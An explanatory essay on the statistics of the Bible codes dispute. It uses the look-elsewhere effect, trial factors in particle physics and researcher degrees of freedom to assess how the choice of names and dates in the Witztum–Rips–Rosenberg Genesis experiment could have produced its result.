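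Hidden messages are harder to find in English than in Hebrew because written English includes the vowels. Other people have found them in much shorter texts. Schmeh recounts that Wolfgang Hund, a member of a German sceptics' organisation, found in the fairy tale *Little Red Riding Hood* a whole sentence about the entertainer Uri Geller meeting CIA men in Los Angeles.

These finds remove Drosnin's reason for believing that the Torah contains a code, which was that such messages could not be found in other books. They don't prove that the Torah contains no code.

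### Correcting for the number of looks

When the number of looks is known, the correction is simple. Suppose a searcher looks in N places, each with a probability p of showing a striking pattern by chance. The probability that a given place shows nothing is 1 − p. If the places are independent, the probability that all of them show nothing is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one striking pattern is

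```
global probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N
```

Statisticians call p the local p-value, because it applies to one place chosen beforehand. The global p-value applies to the whole search. With 1,000 independent looks and a local p-value of 0.001, the global p-value is 0.63. Even a result as rare as WRR's 1 in 60,000 has a 50% chance of turning up at least once in about 41,600 independent looks.

The Bonferroni bound, which WRR used for their four statistics, is that the global p-value is at most N × p, whether or not the looks are independent. The two formulas agree almost exactly for small values, but both can overcorrect if the looks overlap. Searches for "bomb" and "bombs" overlap, for example, because every "bombs" contains a "bomb".

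Overlap is a practical problem in particle physics. A new particle often shows up as a bump, a surplus of collisions in which the decay products add up to one particular mass. Physicists who don't know the mass must test every value in a range, but tests at neighbouring values use nearly the same collisions. Counting each test as a separate look would make the correction far too severe.

Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, adapted a method by the statistician Robert Davies. They draw a curve that shows, for each mass, how strongly the data favour a bump there. In data without a particle, the curve still rises and falls. If it exceeds a high level c at any mass, it must either start above c or cross c from below at least once. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most the probability of starting above c plus the average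 number of upward crossings.

Crossings of a high level are too rare to count directly. To measure them at the level needed for a discovery, one would have to simulate about 10 million experiments. But Davies had worked out how the number falls as the level rises, so it is enough to count crossings at a low level c₀ in about a hundred simulations and extrapolate:

```
global probability ≤ local probability + N(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)
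```

Here N(c₀) is the average number of crossings at the low level, and the formula applies when the bump's height is the only other unknown. In their example, Gross and Vitells counted an average of 4.34 crossings at a level of 0.5. A bump of four standard deviations, or 4 sigma, corresponds to a level of 4² = 16. Its local probability is about 6 in 100,000. The second term is 4.34 × e^(−7.75), or about 0.0019, so such a bump is about 30 times more likely to turn up in the whole search than in a single look. Physicists call this ratio the trial factor.

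A real signal can remain significant after the correction. When the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the local significance was 5.9 sigma. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives a trial factor of about 100, which still left a global significance of 5.1 sigma.

### The bump at 750 GeV

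In December 2015 the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported a surplus of photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. No known particle could explain it. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on what it might be, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016).

The local significance at ATLAS was 3.9 sigma, or about 1 in 21,000. But the physicists had searched all masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and let the width of the bump vary between zero and 10% of its mass. To correct for this, the ATLAS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, simulated many experiments without a new particle, searched each one over the same range, and recorded its most striking bump. The global significance was 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56, which makes the trial factor around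 370. A second ATLAS search, aimed at a different kind of particle, also gave 2.1 sigma, but it used many of the same collisions and so added little evidence.

CMS had a weaker bump at nearly the same mass. Its global significance was below 1 sigma in the 2015 data alone. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), which proposed an explanation, reports 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 globally when the 2012 data are included. The agreement between the two detectors was a good reason for interest, because neither global figure takes it into account. But the agreement was only partial, since the ATLAS data favoured a broad bump, 45 GeV wide, and the CMS data a narrow one.

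The collider then produced about four times as much data in 2016 as it had in 2015. This time there was a definite place to look. The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, found no surplus near 750 GeV, using rules for selecting collisions that the physicists had settled before they inspected the relevant masses. Lenzi (2016), in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, reported the same for ATLAS. The significance near 750 GeV fell as follows:

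| Data | Local significance | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma |
| ATLAS, 2015 and 2016 | 2.3 sigma | below 1 sigma |
| CMS, 2012 and 2015 | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma |
| CMS, 2012, 2015 and 2016 | 1.9 sigma | below 1 sigma |

New bumps had meanwhile appeared elsewhere. The largest in the 2016 CMS data was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma, and the largest in the combined ATLAS data was at 1,600 GeV, with 2.4 sigma. Both were below 1 sigma after correction. If the physicists had kept switching to whichever bump was largest, they would always have had something to announce.

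The correction covered only the masses and widths in the search. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2* that using a more flexible curve for the ordinary photon pairs lowered the local significance from 3.9 to 2 sigma. Simulations that repeat the original analysis can't correct for a questionable choice of curve, because they use the same curve.

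### When nobody can count the looks

All these corrections depend on defining exactly what was searched. Grosso and colleagues explain that even in physics it is not always clear what "elsewhere" includes. A student may count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of the experiment could reasonably count every analysis that hundreds of colleagues are running. The same bump has a different global p-value under each count, so Grosso and colleagues ask physicists to state which definition they used.

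In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that experiments across particle physics were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone should then produce about three 4-sigma bumps and more than a hundred 3-sigma bumps each year, which could account for the many claimed particles that nobody managed to confirm. He advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma.

A colleague, G. Lynch, had a program called GAME that hid a physicist's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first physicist to try it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. This check works without counting how many places were searched, because the physicist judges the simulated graphs in the same way as the real one.

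A search is harder to correct after the fact. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) examines a claim for a particle with a mass of about 151 GeV. The physicists behind the claim had multiplied their local p-value by 5. The comment replaces the 5 with a calculated trial factor of about 12, which still leaves a significance of 3.5 sigma. But it argues that a proper global figure must include every test the physicists would have made if the data had been different. Nobody outside the group knew their plan, so the comment calls the remaining look-elsewhere effects "imponderable".

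The problem is much worse with Drosnin. Even with a complete record of his searches, we would also need to know which other names, phrases and translations he would have accepted. Suppose an array has a local probability of one in a million. If he had a thousand independent chances to find something equally good, the global probability is about 1 in 1,000. With a million chances, it is 63%. Both numbers of chances are defensible, and whether the array is remarkable depends on which one we use. Bar-Hillel and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can responsibly calculate a probability for such a find. The same problem arises when someone tries one secret key after another on a text until a watermark seems to appear.

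### Why WRR's test was different

Rips saw this problem early, which is why, according to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, he wanted a systematic test. He and Witztum looked for a list of related words that they could draw up by objective rules, without first searching Genesis for words that worked.

Their experiment limited each of the choices Drosnin was free to make. Each rabbi's name was paired with his own dates, so the researchers could not search for a suitable word nearby. Fixed rules also set the skips and row lengths. For example, their rules would limit the skip to about 760 for HIDDEN in 100,000 letters of English.

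The permutation test then accounted for the remaining looks, much as the simulated experiments did at ATLAS. If the procedure tended to produce close pairs by chance, the random pairings would benefit too, though not all equally. The objection that anything can be found in a long text therefore doesn't explain why the correct pairing did better than nearly all the others. McKay's arrays from *Moby Dick* refute Drosnin but don't affect this result.

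The test took the list of names and dates as given, so it could account only for searches made within the test itself. If the people who compiled the list had several acceptable spellings or titles for a rabbi, each choice was another chance to improve the result, and randomly re-pairing the names and dates could not correct for that.

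## How choices about names and dates could produce the result

WRR stated one hypothesis and tested it with one published procedure, but someone who compiled the list of names could still have tuned the result by preferring spellings that lie near the right dates in Genesis. As a simplified example, suppose there are 32 rabbis, each with one name and one date, and the distances are independent random numbers, so there is no code. P2 is then a true probability and typically comes out near 0.5. If every rabbi instead has several correct spellings and the compiler always picks the one closest to the date, P2 typically falls to about 0.006 with two spellings to choose from, about 1 in 18,000 with three, and about one in a million with four, even though every name is genuine and the test is unchanged.

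A compiler of WRR's list would not have needed to go that far, because a handful of appellations accounted for most of the result.

### Rabbis and dates

The choice of rabbis left little freedom, since WRR took everyone whose encyclopedia entry had a certain length and mentioned a date. McKay and colleagues found at least seven mistakes in how WRR applied this rule to their two lists, but the mistakes had only a minor effect.

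The dates left more room for choice. The preprints show that WRR drew them from many sources, although readers of the 1994 paper could easily assume that they all came from the same encyclopedia. WRR left out some of the encyclopedia's dates as disputed but kept at least two other disputed ones. They corrected some dates but left in at least two that were probably wrong. They added the birth date of the Baal Shem Tov, the founder of Hasidism, to the first list, although the encyclopedia doesn't give it. They added no birth dates to the second list, even though several were easy to find.

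These decisions did not all favour WRR. Including the Baal Shem Tov's birth date made the first list's permutation rank about five times stronger, but WRR also left out Rabbi Yaakov Emden's birth date, which would have made the second list's rank about three times stronger.

### Eight ways to write a date

WRR used only the day and the month, and wrote them in three forms. Hebrew has at least five others. McKay and colleagues ran the test with each form on its own and recorded the best of the four permutation ranks. The examples in this table are literal translations:

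| Form | Used by WRR? | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Kislev | yes | 0.166 | 0.000017 |
| on-12 Kislev | yes | 0.000008 | 0.0088 |
| 12 in-Kislev | yes | 0.0061 | 0.0088 |
| on-12 in-Kislev | no | 0.068 | 0.43 |
| 12 of-Kislev | no | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| on-12 of-Kislev | no | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 12 of Kislev (separate word for "of") | no | 0.71 | 0.046 |
| on-12 of Kislev (separate word for "of") | no | 0.47 | 0.14 |

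Each of WRR's three date forms does very well on at least one list, and the other five fail on both. The encyclopedia often uses the fourth form in the table, yet that form's rank on the second list is 0.43, which counts against the defence that a code would naturally use the most common forms. When McKay and colleagues wrote every date exactly as the encyclopedia does, the ranks on the two lists were 0.07 and 0.28.

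The eight forms can be combined in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways. McKay and colleagues tried them all and judged each by four measures of success, two for each list. WRR's combination came first on two measures, third on another and sixth on the last. They warned against turning these rankings into a probability, because some forms are more common than others and a sensible researcher would be more likely to pick those.

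WRR also made the odd choice to write the 15th and 16th of the month in both the customary form and an obsolete one. Hebrew numerals add up letters, and 15 would naturally be 10 + 5. But those two letters form part of the name of God, so writers customarily use 9 + 6 instead, and treat 16 in the same way. Without the obsolete form, the rank of the second list would have been about five times weaker. If WRR had written the month Cheshvan in its full form, Marcheshvan, the rank would have been 51 times weaker, although this affects only a few rabbis.

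WRR had already settled the date forms for the first list, so they couldn't adjust them for the second. But anyone who chose the names on the second list could have chosen names that worked with these three forms, and the other five forms would then fail as they do in the table.

### Appellations

The rabbis' names allowed by far the most freedom. John F. Kennedy might also appear in print as Jack Kennedy, JFK or Mr. President. Medieval and early modern rabbis have even more variants, because writers also called them by acronyms and by the titles of their books. Maimonides, for example, is called "Rambam", an acronym of Rabbenu Moshe ben Maimon.

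According to McKay and colleagues, WRR used far fewer than half of the appellations that existed for their rabbis. The 1994 paper says only that Shlomo Zalman Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University, prepared the list with the help of a computer search of Responsa, a database of rabbinical writings. Many appellations in the database are missing from the list, and some on the list are missing from the database, but many readers took the paper's description to mean that the list was complete or that a mechanical rule had produced it. In a lecture around 1985, Rips had described the first list differently: "We took every possible variation we could think of."

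Bar-Natan and McKay (1997) went through the second list name by name in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*. WRR's spelling rules called for both forms of a name when a certain vowel letter is optional. The surname Capusi appears in the database with and without this letter in a ratio of about 3 to 8, but WRR used only the form without it. They did use three forms of another surname: Zacut, Zacuta and Zacuto. For Rabbi Immanuel Hai Ricchi, they included an abbreviation that Bar-Natan and McKay could find only once, in a signature in an addendum that survives in one or two copies.

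WRR didn't always keep the search for names separate from the search in the text. The first list, in their 1986 preprint, included "ha'Chaim", which WRR themselves said was not a genuine appellation. McKay (1998), in *The pseudo-appellation ha'Chaim*, points out that they had looked for it in Genesis before including it, and that it performs better than any genuine appellation on the list, with one possible exception. He sees no clear sign of deception in the preprint, only "naive ignorance" of experiments and basic statistics. This one entry doesn't show that the others were chosen in the same way, and it isn't direct evidence about the second list.

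### A rival list for *War and Peace*

Bar-Natan and McKay designed their rival list to succeed in *War and Peace*. They used the same Hebrew text that WRR had used as a control, which has 78,064 letters, the length of Genesis. They kept the same 32 rabbis and allowed themselves to bend the rules about as much as they thought WRR had. For example, they replaced WRR's common spelling of Horowitz with another common spelling.

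A new list kept 83 of WRR's appellations, dropped 20 and added 29. It had a significance level of one in a million in *War and Peace* but an uninteresting level in Genesis. Menachem Cohen, a biblical scholar at Bar-Ilan, saw "no essential difference" in quality between the two lists, and a rabbi who looked at both found them "equally appalling".

WRR's supporters objected to many of the changes, and in 1999 Bar-Natan and McKay published a revised list that was closer to WRR's. They also removed three rabbis, added one whom WRR had wrongly left out, and added a birth date for Ricchi. These are the permutation ranks, out of 100 million:

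| List and text | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival list in *War and Peace* | 20,887 | 1,091 | 831 | 57 |
| Rival list in Genesis | 14,179,712 | 1,299,355 | 16,825,659 | 724,260 |
| WRR's list in Genesis, as published | 45,300 | 500 | 57,000 | 400 |

The critics' more precise figure for WRR's best rank is about 68 in 100 million, still slightly weaker than the rival list's 57 in 100 million. The rival list also shows a weak form of WRR's result in Genesis, where its best rank is about 0.007, or 0.03 after the Bonferroni correction. Bar-Natan and McKay attribute this to the many names the two lists share.

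Nobody believes that Tolstoy's translator encoded the names of rabbis, so the rival list's success must come from its compilers' choices. If that list really is as good as WRR's, then WRR's experiment allowed enough freedom to produce their result. This doesn't show that anybody used that freedom in Genesis. McKay and colleagues looked for evidence of that by examining how WRR's result responded to small changes.

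### Changing one choice at a time

WRR had to make dozens of decisions that the idea of a code doesn't settle, such as how many row lengths to try. If there were a real code, some of these decisions should have helped the result and others should have hurt it, whereas almost any change should weaken the result if someone had tuned the experiment to produce it.

McKay and colleagues therefore changed one decision at a time, left everything else as it was, and recomputed the result. For each list they reported the permutation rank and the value of P2 or P4, divided by the figure for WRR's original version. A ratio above 1 means that the change weakened the result, and a ratio below 1 means that it strengthened it. These are some of the ratios for the permutation ranks:

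| Change to the measure | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Take the square root of the total distance between two ELSs | 120 | 99 |
| Measure between the midpoints of the words, not their closest letters | 3.7 | 92 |
| Try 5 row lengths for each skip, not 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Try 20 row lengths for each skip | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Allow about 5 expected ELSs for each word, not 10 | 1.6 | 19.5 |
| Allow about 50 expected ELSs for each word | 4.1 | 79 |
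| Misspace the last two letters, not the last three | 4.5 | 28 |
| Misspace only the dates, not the names | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Leave out rabbis who yield no distance | 0.4 | 7.8 |

Most of the ratios are above 1. McKay and colleagues also tried 67 other formulas for the distance between two ELSs, and none of them improved the permutation rank of either list. For the second list, 19 of these formulas improved P4 but worsened the permutation rank each time, which means they had made distances smaller in general, including those in the random pairings.

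WRR wrote that they limited the expected number of ELSs to about ten only to save computing time. If so, a higher limit should bring the calculation closer to what they wanted to measure, but it weakens the result, by a factor of 79 for the second list when the limit is 50. McKay and colleagues also repeated the calculation using only the pairs of ELSs added when the limit rises from 10 to 20, and none of the permutation ranks was below 0.34.

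But some changes improve the result. Using five row lengths instead of ten makes the rank of the second list five times stronger. Anyone who had systematically tried different numbers of row lengths on that list would probably have found this, which suggests that nobody fine-tuned this part of the measure, at least not for the second list.

### How tuning one choice can affect the others

McKay and colleagues explain that tuning one part of an experiment can make other parts look tuned too, and they do not accuse WRR of having tried all these versions. Suppose a compiler checks several spellings of each name and keeps those that come close to the dates, measuring between the nearest letters. Some of these spellings will do less well when the measure uses midpoints instead. If a critic later changes the measure but keeps the spellings, the result gets weaker, and it looks as if somebody tried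 both measures and picked the better one, even though the compiler may never have thought of the second.

The first list had already fixed most of the measure and the date forms, so the main freedom left for the second list was the choice of appellations, along with some details of the test. If someone had tuned the appellations, changing the measure would still weaken the result.

One objection to the study is that extreme results tend to become less extreme when people repeat a measurement, even if nobody has tuned anything. The student with the top mark in one exam usually does a little worse in the next, because the top mark was partly luck. WRR's result might weaken for the same reason. McKay and colleagues agree that this would happen if the result were luck. But WRR say it isn't luck, and if Genesis really contains the code, there is no obvious reason why small changes to the measure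 should nearly always weaken the result.

This is a good answer to WRR, but it leaves two gaps. First, a result can reflect a real effect and still include some luck, in which case changes would weaken it somewhat. Second, we would expect changes to weaken the result whether it came from luck or from tuning, so the study of variations can't be used to distinguish the two. It is evidence for tuning mainly because a 1 in 60,000 stroke of luck is so improbable.

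The critics considered how to quantify their evidence. An experiment with n decisions, each with two options, has 2ⁿ possible versions. If any two changes that each weaken the result also weaken it together, then the number of single changes that weaken a randomly chosen version follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses. With 20 decisions, about ten of the single changes should weaken an average version. Only about one version in a million would become weaker whichever of the 20 changes was made.

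McKay and colleagues used this only as a rough guide. Many of WRR's decisions had more than two options, some options were incompatible, and some decisions were arguably not arbitrary. The critics also couldn't tell how closely the real experiment satisfied the assumption about pairs of changes. Because the 67 distance formulas measure much the same thing, 67 weaker results are far less evidence than 67 independent ones would be. The critics left readers to judge for themselves. In *The Analysis of Variations*, McKay later called the study indirect evidence and based the main case on the appellations.

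### The seventy nations

WRR's experiment with the nations of the world shows a single choice more clearly, because the critics could list many of the alternatives. Chapter 10 of Genesis names 70 descendants of Noah, whom Jewish tradition regards as the founders of the world's nations. Two names occur twice, leaving 68 different ones. For each name, WRR formed phrases such as "nation of Gomer", "country of Gomer", "language of Gomer" and "script of Gomer", and looked for them as ELSs near where the name appears in the ordinary text. They reported a significance level of 4 in a billion.

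WRR took the four attributes from a commentary on the Book of Job by the Vilna Gaon, an 18th-century rabbi, who wrote that nations differ in name, country, language and script. Bar-Natan and colleagues tested 136 words that could go in front of a nation's name, including WRR's four and others such as "king of", "army of" and "sons of". Overall the scores looked random, but three of WRR's four words took the top three places.

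If all 136 words had been equally likely choices, the probability that four picks would include the top three would be about 1 in 100,000. They were not equally likely, because "language of" is a more natural attribute of a nation than "sins of". But the Vilna Gaon's commentary doesn't fully explain WRR's choices. He used a different Hebrew word for "language", which did much worse. His first attribute was the nation's name, for which the obvious choices would be "name of" or the plain name. Both did poorly, and WRR used "nation of" instead.

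The Vilna Gaon also listed four attributes of nations in other commentaries. The list in his commentary on Isaiah gives a permutation rank of 0.06, and the one in his commentary on Esther gives 0.008, compared with about 6 in a million for WRR's four words. Bar-Natan and colleagues also inserted the chapter with the nations' names into *War and Peace* and found a rival source of words for that text. The medieval rabbi Nachmanides wrote of heavenly guardians of the nations, whom he called kings, princes, wakeful ones and gods. These four words gave a rank of 5 in 100 million in *War and Peace*, about a hundred times better than WRR's four words in Genesis. In Genesis itself, their rank was an ordinary 0.31.

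The same paper by WRR contains an experiment that left them no such choice. They had paired men's first names from a dictionary with phrases meaning "a name beginning with" the right letter, and got a significance level of 0.0009. They then repeated the test with the dictionary's list of women's names and got no significant result. McKay and colleagues point out that this second test was the only experiment WRR reported whose design left no freedom, and the only one that failed.

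### Two lists that agree too closely

WRR's two lists of rabbis gave more similar results than one would expect. In the preprints, P2 was 1.29 × 10⁻⁹ for the first list and 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ for the second, a ratio of 1.12. To see how unusual this is, the critics repeatedly divided the 66 rabbis at random into groups of 34 and 32 and calculated P2 for each group. The larger value was typically about 700 times the smaller, and the ratio was 1.12 or less in fewer than one division in a hundred.

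Such similar P2 values for the two lists would be surprising even if the code were real, because P2 depends so heavily on a few small distances that two honest samples should give very different values. The similarity would make sense if someone had kept adjusting the second list until it scored as well as the first. At the time, WRR still believed that P2 was a probability, and psychologists have found that scientists expect a repeated experiment to resemble the original more closely than it is likely to.

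Other results were also suspiciously neat. On texts other than Genesis, WRR hoped to find distances spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two of the three graphs in their 1987 preprint were flatter than at least 98% of samples drawn from an even distribution.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the critics noticed the agreement first and calculated its probability afterwards. They could have noticed many other coincidences, so the look-elsewhere effect applies to them too. They acknowledge this about the P2 values and say they don't want to conclude too much. Their experiment with Gans's list of cities was a better test, because they already knew what to look for. The two groups of rabbis were again unusually alike, and fewer than 0.2% of random divisions produced a closer match.

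### Havlin's statement and Witztum's defence

The core of WRR's defence is that tuning could not have taken place when the names were chosen if the person choosing them didn't know which ones did well in Genesis. Havlin later wrote that Witztum had asked him for the first list in the Hebrew year 5746 (1985–86) and for the second a year later, and that he had prepared both himself, using his own judgement and the Responsa database. In *A Refutation Refuted* (1998), Witztum adds that Havlin had no idea which names would succeed, and argues that the rules could therefore be entirely arbitrary without making the result invalid.

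The argument is logically sound, and Witztum also has some evidence for it. In his 1996 account, Havlin acknowledged that he had left out some names by mistake, or for reasons he could no longer remember. Witztum counted ten of these names that were of suitable length, seven of which occur as ELSs in Genesis. Adding the seven reduces P2 by a factor of 20 and gives P4 a rank of 18 in 100 million, almost four times better than for WRR's list without them. Someone choosing names to improve the result should have included them.

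This shows that the list wasn't the best possible one, but a list can be biased without being the best possible. McKay's *Codes in War and Peace* argues that WRR's inconsistencies worked in their favour on the whole, though not in every case. The three spellings of Zacut helped them a great deal, while leaving out variants of other names made no difference or hurt the result. Havlin also identified the missing names about ten years after drawing up the lists, while answering questions from the critics, so they are not an independent sample.

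The documents leave Havlin's role uncertain. WRR's first two preprints thank him only for "valuable advices", and the earliest clear statement that he prepared the appellations is from about 1992. Havlin and Witztum also disagree about who checked the dates of birth and death. Witztum says that he checked and corrected them himself and that Havlin dealt only with the names, but Havlin wrote in June 1997 that he had checked the dates too and that "no one else introduced any corrections or changes". One of them must be wrong, which isn't surprising after ten years, but it makes their memories weak evidence on such an important point.

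In *Concerning Witztum's response to our article*, the critics doubted that an expert like Havlin could have approved the date WRR's list gives for Rabbi Yaakov Beirav's death. The list says 30 Nisan, but one of Beirav's students recorded that he died on a Saturday, and 30 Nisan can never fall on a Saturday. The critics' argument is weak if Witztum is right that Havlin wasn't responsible for the dates, and it isn't evidence about who chose the names.

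Witztum also defended his work by attacking Bar-Natan and McKay's list for *War and Peace*. He agreed that one can make any text succeed by ignoring the rules, and argued that they had done so. By his count, they had added eight abbreviations that nobody pronounces, several names that broke rules of spelling or usage, and eight names that were invented. One of the invented names, meaning roughly "the second Ra'avad", came from a book that numbered several rabbis with the same acronym, and the critics had also got its grammar wrong. Witztum conceded that Havlin had wrongly left out up to five names, but two of these don't occur in Genesis and the other three would have improved the result.

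Some of these criticisms were fair, and the critics removed a number of the disputed names. But the revised list of 1999 performed better than the first, so the success in *War and Peace* did not depend on the names they had removed. Witztum cited letters from four rabbis who supported his criticism. Because the letters date from before the revised list, they can't settle whether it is as good as WRR's. The critics' detailed defence of that list came from an anonymous expert, so readers can check his sources but not his qualifications. McKay says the expert stayed anonymous because other religious critics of the codes had been harassed.

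The more basic problem is that many of the rules Witztum accused the critics of breaking first became public in Havlin's account of 1996, nine or ten years after the lists. Nobody can tell whether rules written down so late guided the choices or were made to fit them. For example, Havlin explained in that account that he had left out an acronym for Rabbi Chaim Abulafia because other rabbis shared it. Bar-Natan and McKay replied that he had used another shared acronym, "the Ra'avad", for two different rabbis. Witztum maintains that Havlin had followed the rules from the start and gives examples from the first list. That may be true of some rules, but McKay notes that certain rules apply to only one word in WRR's data.

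Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct how the names were chosen. To avoid this problem, the critics asked an independent historian, Simcha Emanuel, to compile names for the same rabbis without seeing WRR's list. His names produced no significant result.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists ran into the same problem a decade later. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that researchers leave open until they have seen some of their data. They simulated thousands of experiments in which there was no effect at all. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 5% of these should be significant by chance. The authors then gave the imaginary researcher some common freedoms:

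| Freedom | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people in each group, and add 10 more if the result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Take the participants' sex into account, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report all of them or any two | 12.6% |
| All four freedoms together | 60.7% |

None of these decisions would look suspicious in a published paper. "False-Positive Psychology" demonstrates this with a real experiment in which students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a neutral piece of music. The researchers adjusted for the age of the students' fathers and found that the Beatles song had made students almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04. They had collected many other measurements but reported only the ones that helped produce this result.

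The percentages don't apply to WRR, who needed a result thousands of times rarer than 1 in 20. But WRR had far more than four decisions to make, and a few lucky choices could change their measure by a factor of hundreds.

Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who tries several analyses and reports one that gives a significant result. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) showed that the p-value can be wrong even if the researcher runs only one analysis. Let y be the data, φ(y) the choices the researcher makes after seeing them, and T(y; φ(y)) the test result. An ordinary p-value assumes that the researcher would have made the same choices with any data. If different data would have led to different choices, T(y; φ(y)) should be compared with T(y′; φ(y′)), where y′ stands for data that might have turned up by chance and φ(y′) for the choices the researcher would then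 have made. Striking results are more common than the ordinary p-value suggests, because each possible data set gets the analysis that seems most sensible for it.

A researcher can favor the result without cheating, and may not even notice that there was a choice. Someone compiling a list of rabbis might hesitate between two spellings, see that one lies closer to the right date in the text of Genesis, and then find a good scholarly reason to prefer it. If the other spelling had been closer, he could probably have found a good reason for that one too. He can truthfully say that he drew up only one list and that every name on it is defensible, but the p-value also depends on which names he would have chosen if the letters of Genesis had been arranged differently.

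## What a plan fixed in advance would have changed

Before seeing the data, a researcher who preregisters a study publishes a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the data to be used and the analysis. Readers then don't have to guess which names a compiler would have chosen if the letters of Genesis had been arranged differently. WRR had no such plan, but their preprints and letters show which choices they had made before each set of results and which they had left open.

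### From the first list to publication

In his lecture around 1985, Rips described an experiment on a particular group of "19 or 20" rabbis. WRR later said that their first experiment used all 34 rabbis in the 1986 preprint, and that they had not known beforehand of any rabbis whose names lay near their dates. McKay and colleagues note the conflict without resolving it. Anyone who had tested 20 rabbis first could have chosen the measure, and the rule for adding the other 14, after seeing the results. A plan from 1985 would show whether the rule for the first list, which required an encyclopedia entry of at least three columns, was set before or after those results.

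The 1986 preprint settled a good deal, including the names and dates, a definition of the distance between two words, and P2. In a letter of 30 December 1986 to David Kazhdan, a Harvard mathematician, Diaconis responded by asking for "a fresh experiment on fresh famous people" and a proper significance test. The test would shift the dates along the list by a random number of places, moving those at the end back to the beginning.

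WRR supplied 32 new rabbis in 1987 but did not report running the test Diaconis had specified. Instead, after removing the appellations of the form "Rabbi X", they showed the distances for a single shift, which gave each rabbi the next rabbi's date. A list of 32 has 31 possible shifts, so it matters whether the shift is picked or drawn at random. McKay writes that WRR's data fail Diaconis's test.

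Removing the "Rabbi X" names also gave WRR two more statistics, P3 and P4, which they had not used for the first list. Adding them hardly affected the result, even though P4 gave the best rank in the published paper. With P1 and P2 alone, the best published rank would have been 5 in a million, and the Bonferroni correction would have doubled it instead of quadrupling it. The result would have been 1 in 100,000, slightly better for WRR than the figure they reported.

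The significance test came last. Diaconis proposed his table of 32 rows and columns in May 1990 and described it again on 5 September, about three years after the second list had appeared. According to Gans, Aumann answered two days later with some details that Diaconis had omitted or left ambiguous. Aumann wrote on a copy of his answer that he had handed it to Diaconis on 9 September, and that Diaconis "looked it over and approved". Even so, WRR ran a different test from the one Diaconis had in mind, and the choice between the two tests changed the result by a factor of hundreds. A worked example with four names, or the program itself, would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

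Diaconis also asked for a third sample in September 1990, but he didn't get one. By then the distance measure and the date forms had circulated for years, and everybody thought they had agreed on a test. A third sample would have been the first for which the measure, the date forms and the test were all settled beforehand.

The lack of a binding agreement hurt WRR too. Their result easily passed Diaconis's threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the paper. Gans says the reasons concerned its "scientific interest" and not its validity. The journal could have decided whether the question was interesting before anyone knew the answer.

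### Why the second list was not a fresh sample

Gans defends the second list with a principle he calls "list 1 - fixed", which holds that WRR could not have adjusted the date forms, or anything else they carried over unchanged from the first list, to fit the new rabbis. The argument is correct, so the 1986 preprint served as a partial plan.

But the preprint left other choices open. Diaconis had not told WRR to use the same encyclopedia, so they chose both the source and the new range of entry lengths. This gave them only a little freedom, because the rule was mechanical once they had chosen it. They still had the most freedom in choosing the appellations, because the first list came with spelling rules but no rule for which names to include.

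It is also unclear what instructions Havlin received. McKay's *Citations* cites a passage in Havlin's 1996 statement that, according to a professional translator, describes filling in a table with one space for "Rabbi X" and another for appellations. If WRR gave him this table, they had already chosen "Rabbi" over the equally possible "Rav", a choice that was very important for the first list. A plan fixed in advance would have included any such table.

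The more basic difficulty is that everyone had access to the text from the start. In a medical trial, the patients' results do not exist when the researchers write the plan. Genesis had been finished for more than two thousand years, and anyone with WRR's program could check whether a name lay near a date. The 32 rabbis were new in that they had not appeared in the first preprint, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had looked up their names before the list was final. McKay and colleagues mention the possibility that WRR knew of some successful examples earlier than they acknowledged.

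Publishing the rules first would not entirely solve this, because someone could search Genesis privately and then write rules that fit. For a fixed text, the plan also has to prevent anyone who has searched the text from choosing the words. The words can come from a mechanical rule written by somebody else or from an expert who doesn't know which names succeed, and the critics tried both methods.

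### Emanuel's lists

Simcha Emanuel, the historian who compiled names without seeing WRR's list, was a specialist in rabbinical history at Tel Aviv University. McKay and colleagues told him which 32 rabbis to cover and left the choice of names and spellings to his professional judgement. He consulted another historian, David Assaf, and the two also corrected some of the encyclopedia's dates. Their list looked quite different from WRR's. The smallest of its four permutation ranks was 0.233, which is far from unusual, since the smallest of four independent ranks would be below 0.16 half of the time by chance.

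Emanuel then compiled names for 26 rabbis whom nobody had used before, with entries of 1 to 1.5 columns. This was roughly the third sample Diaconis had wanted. The smallest rank was 0.404.

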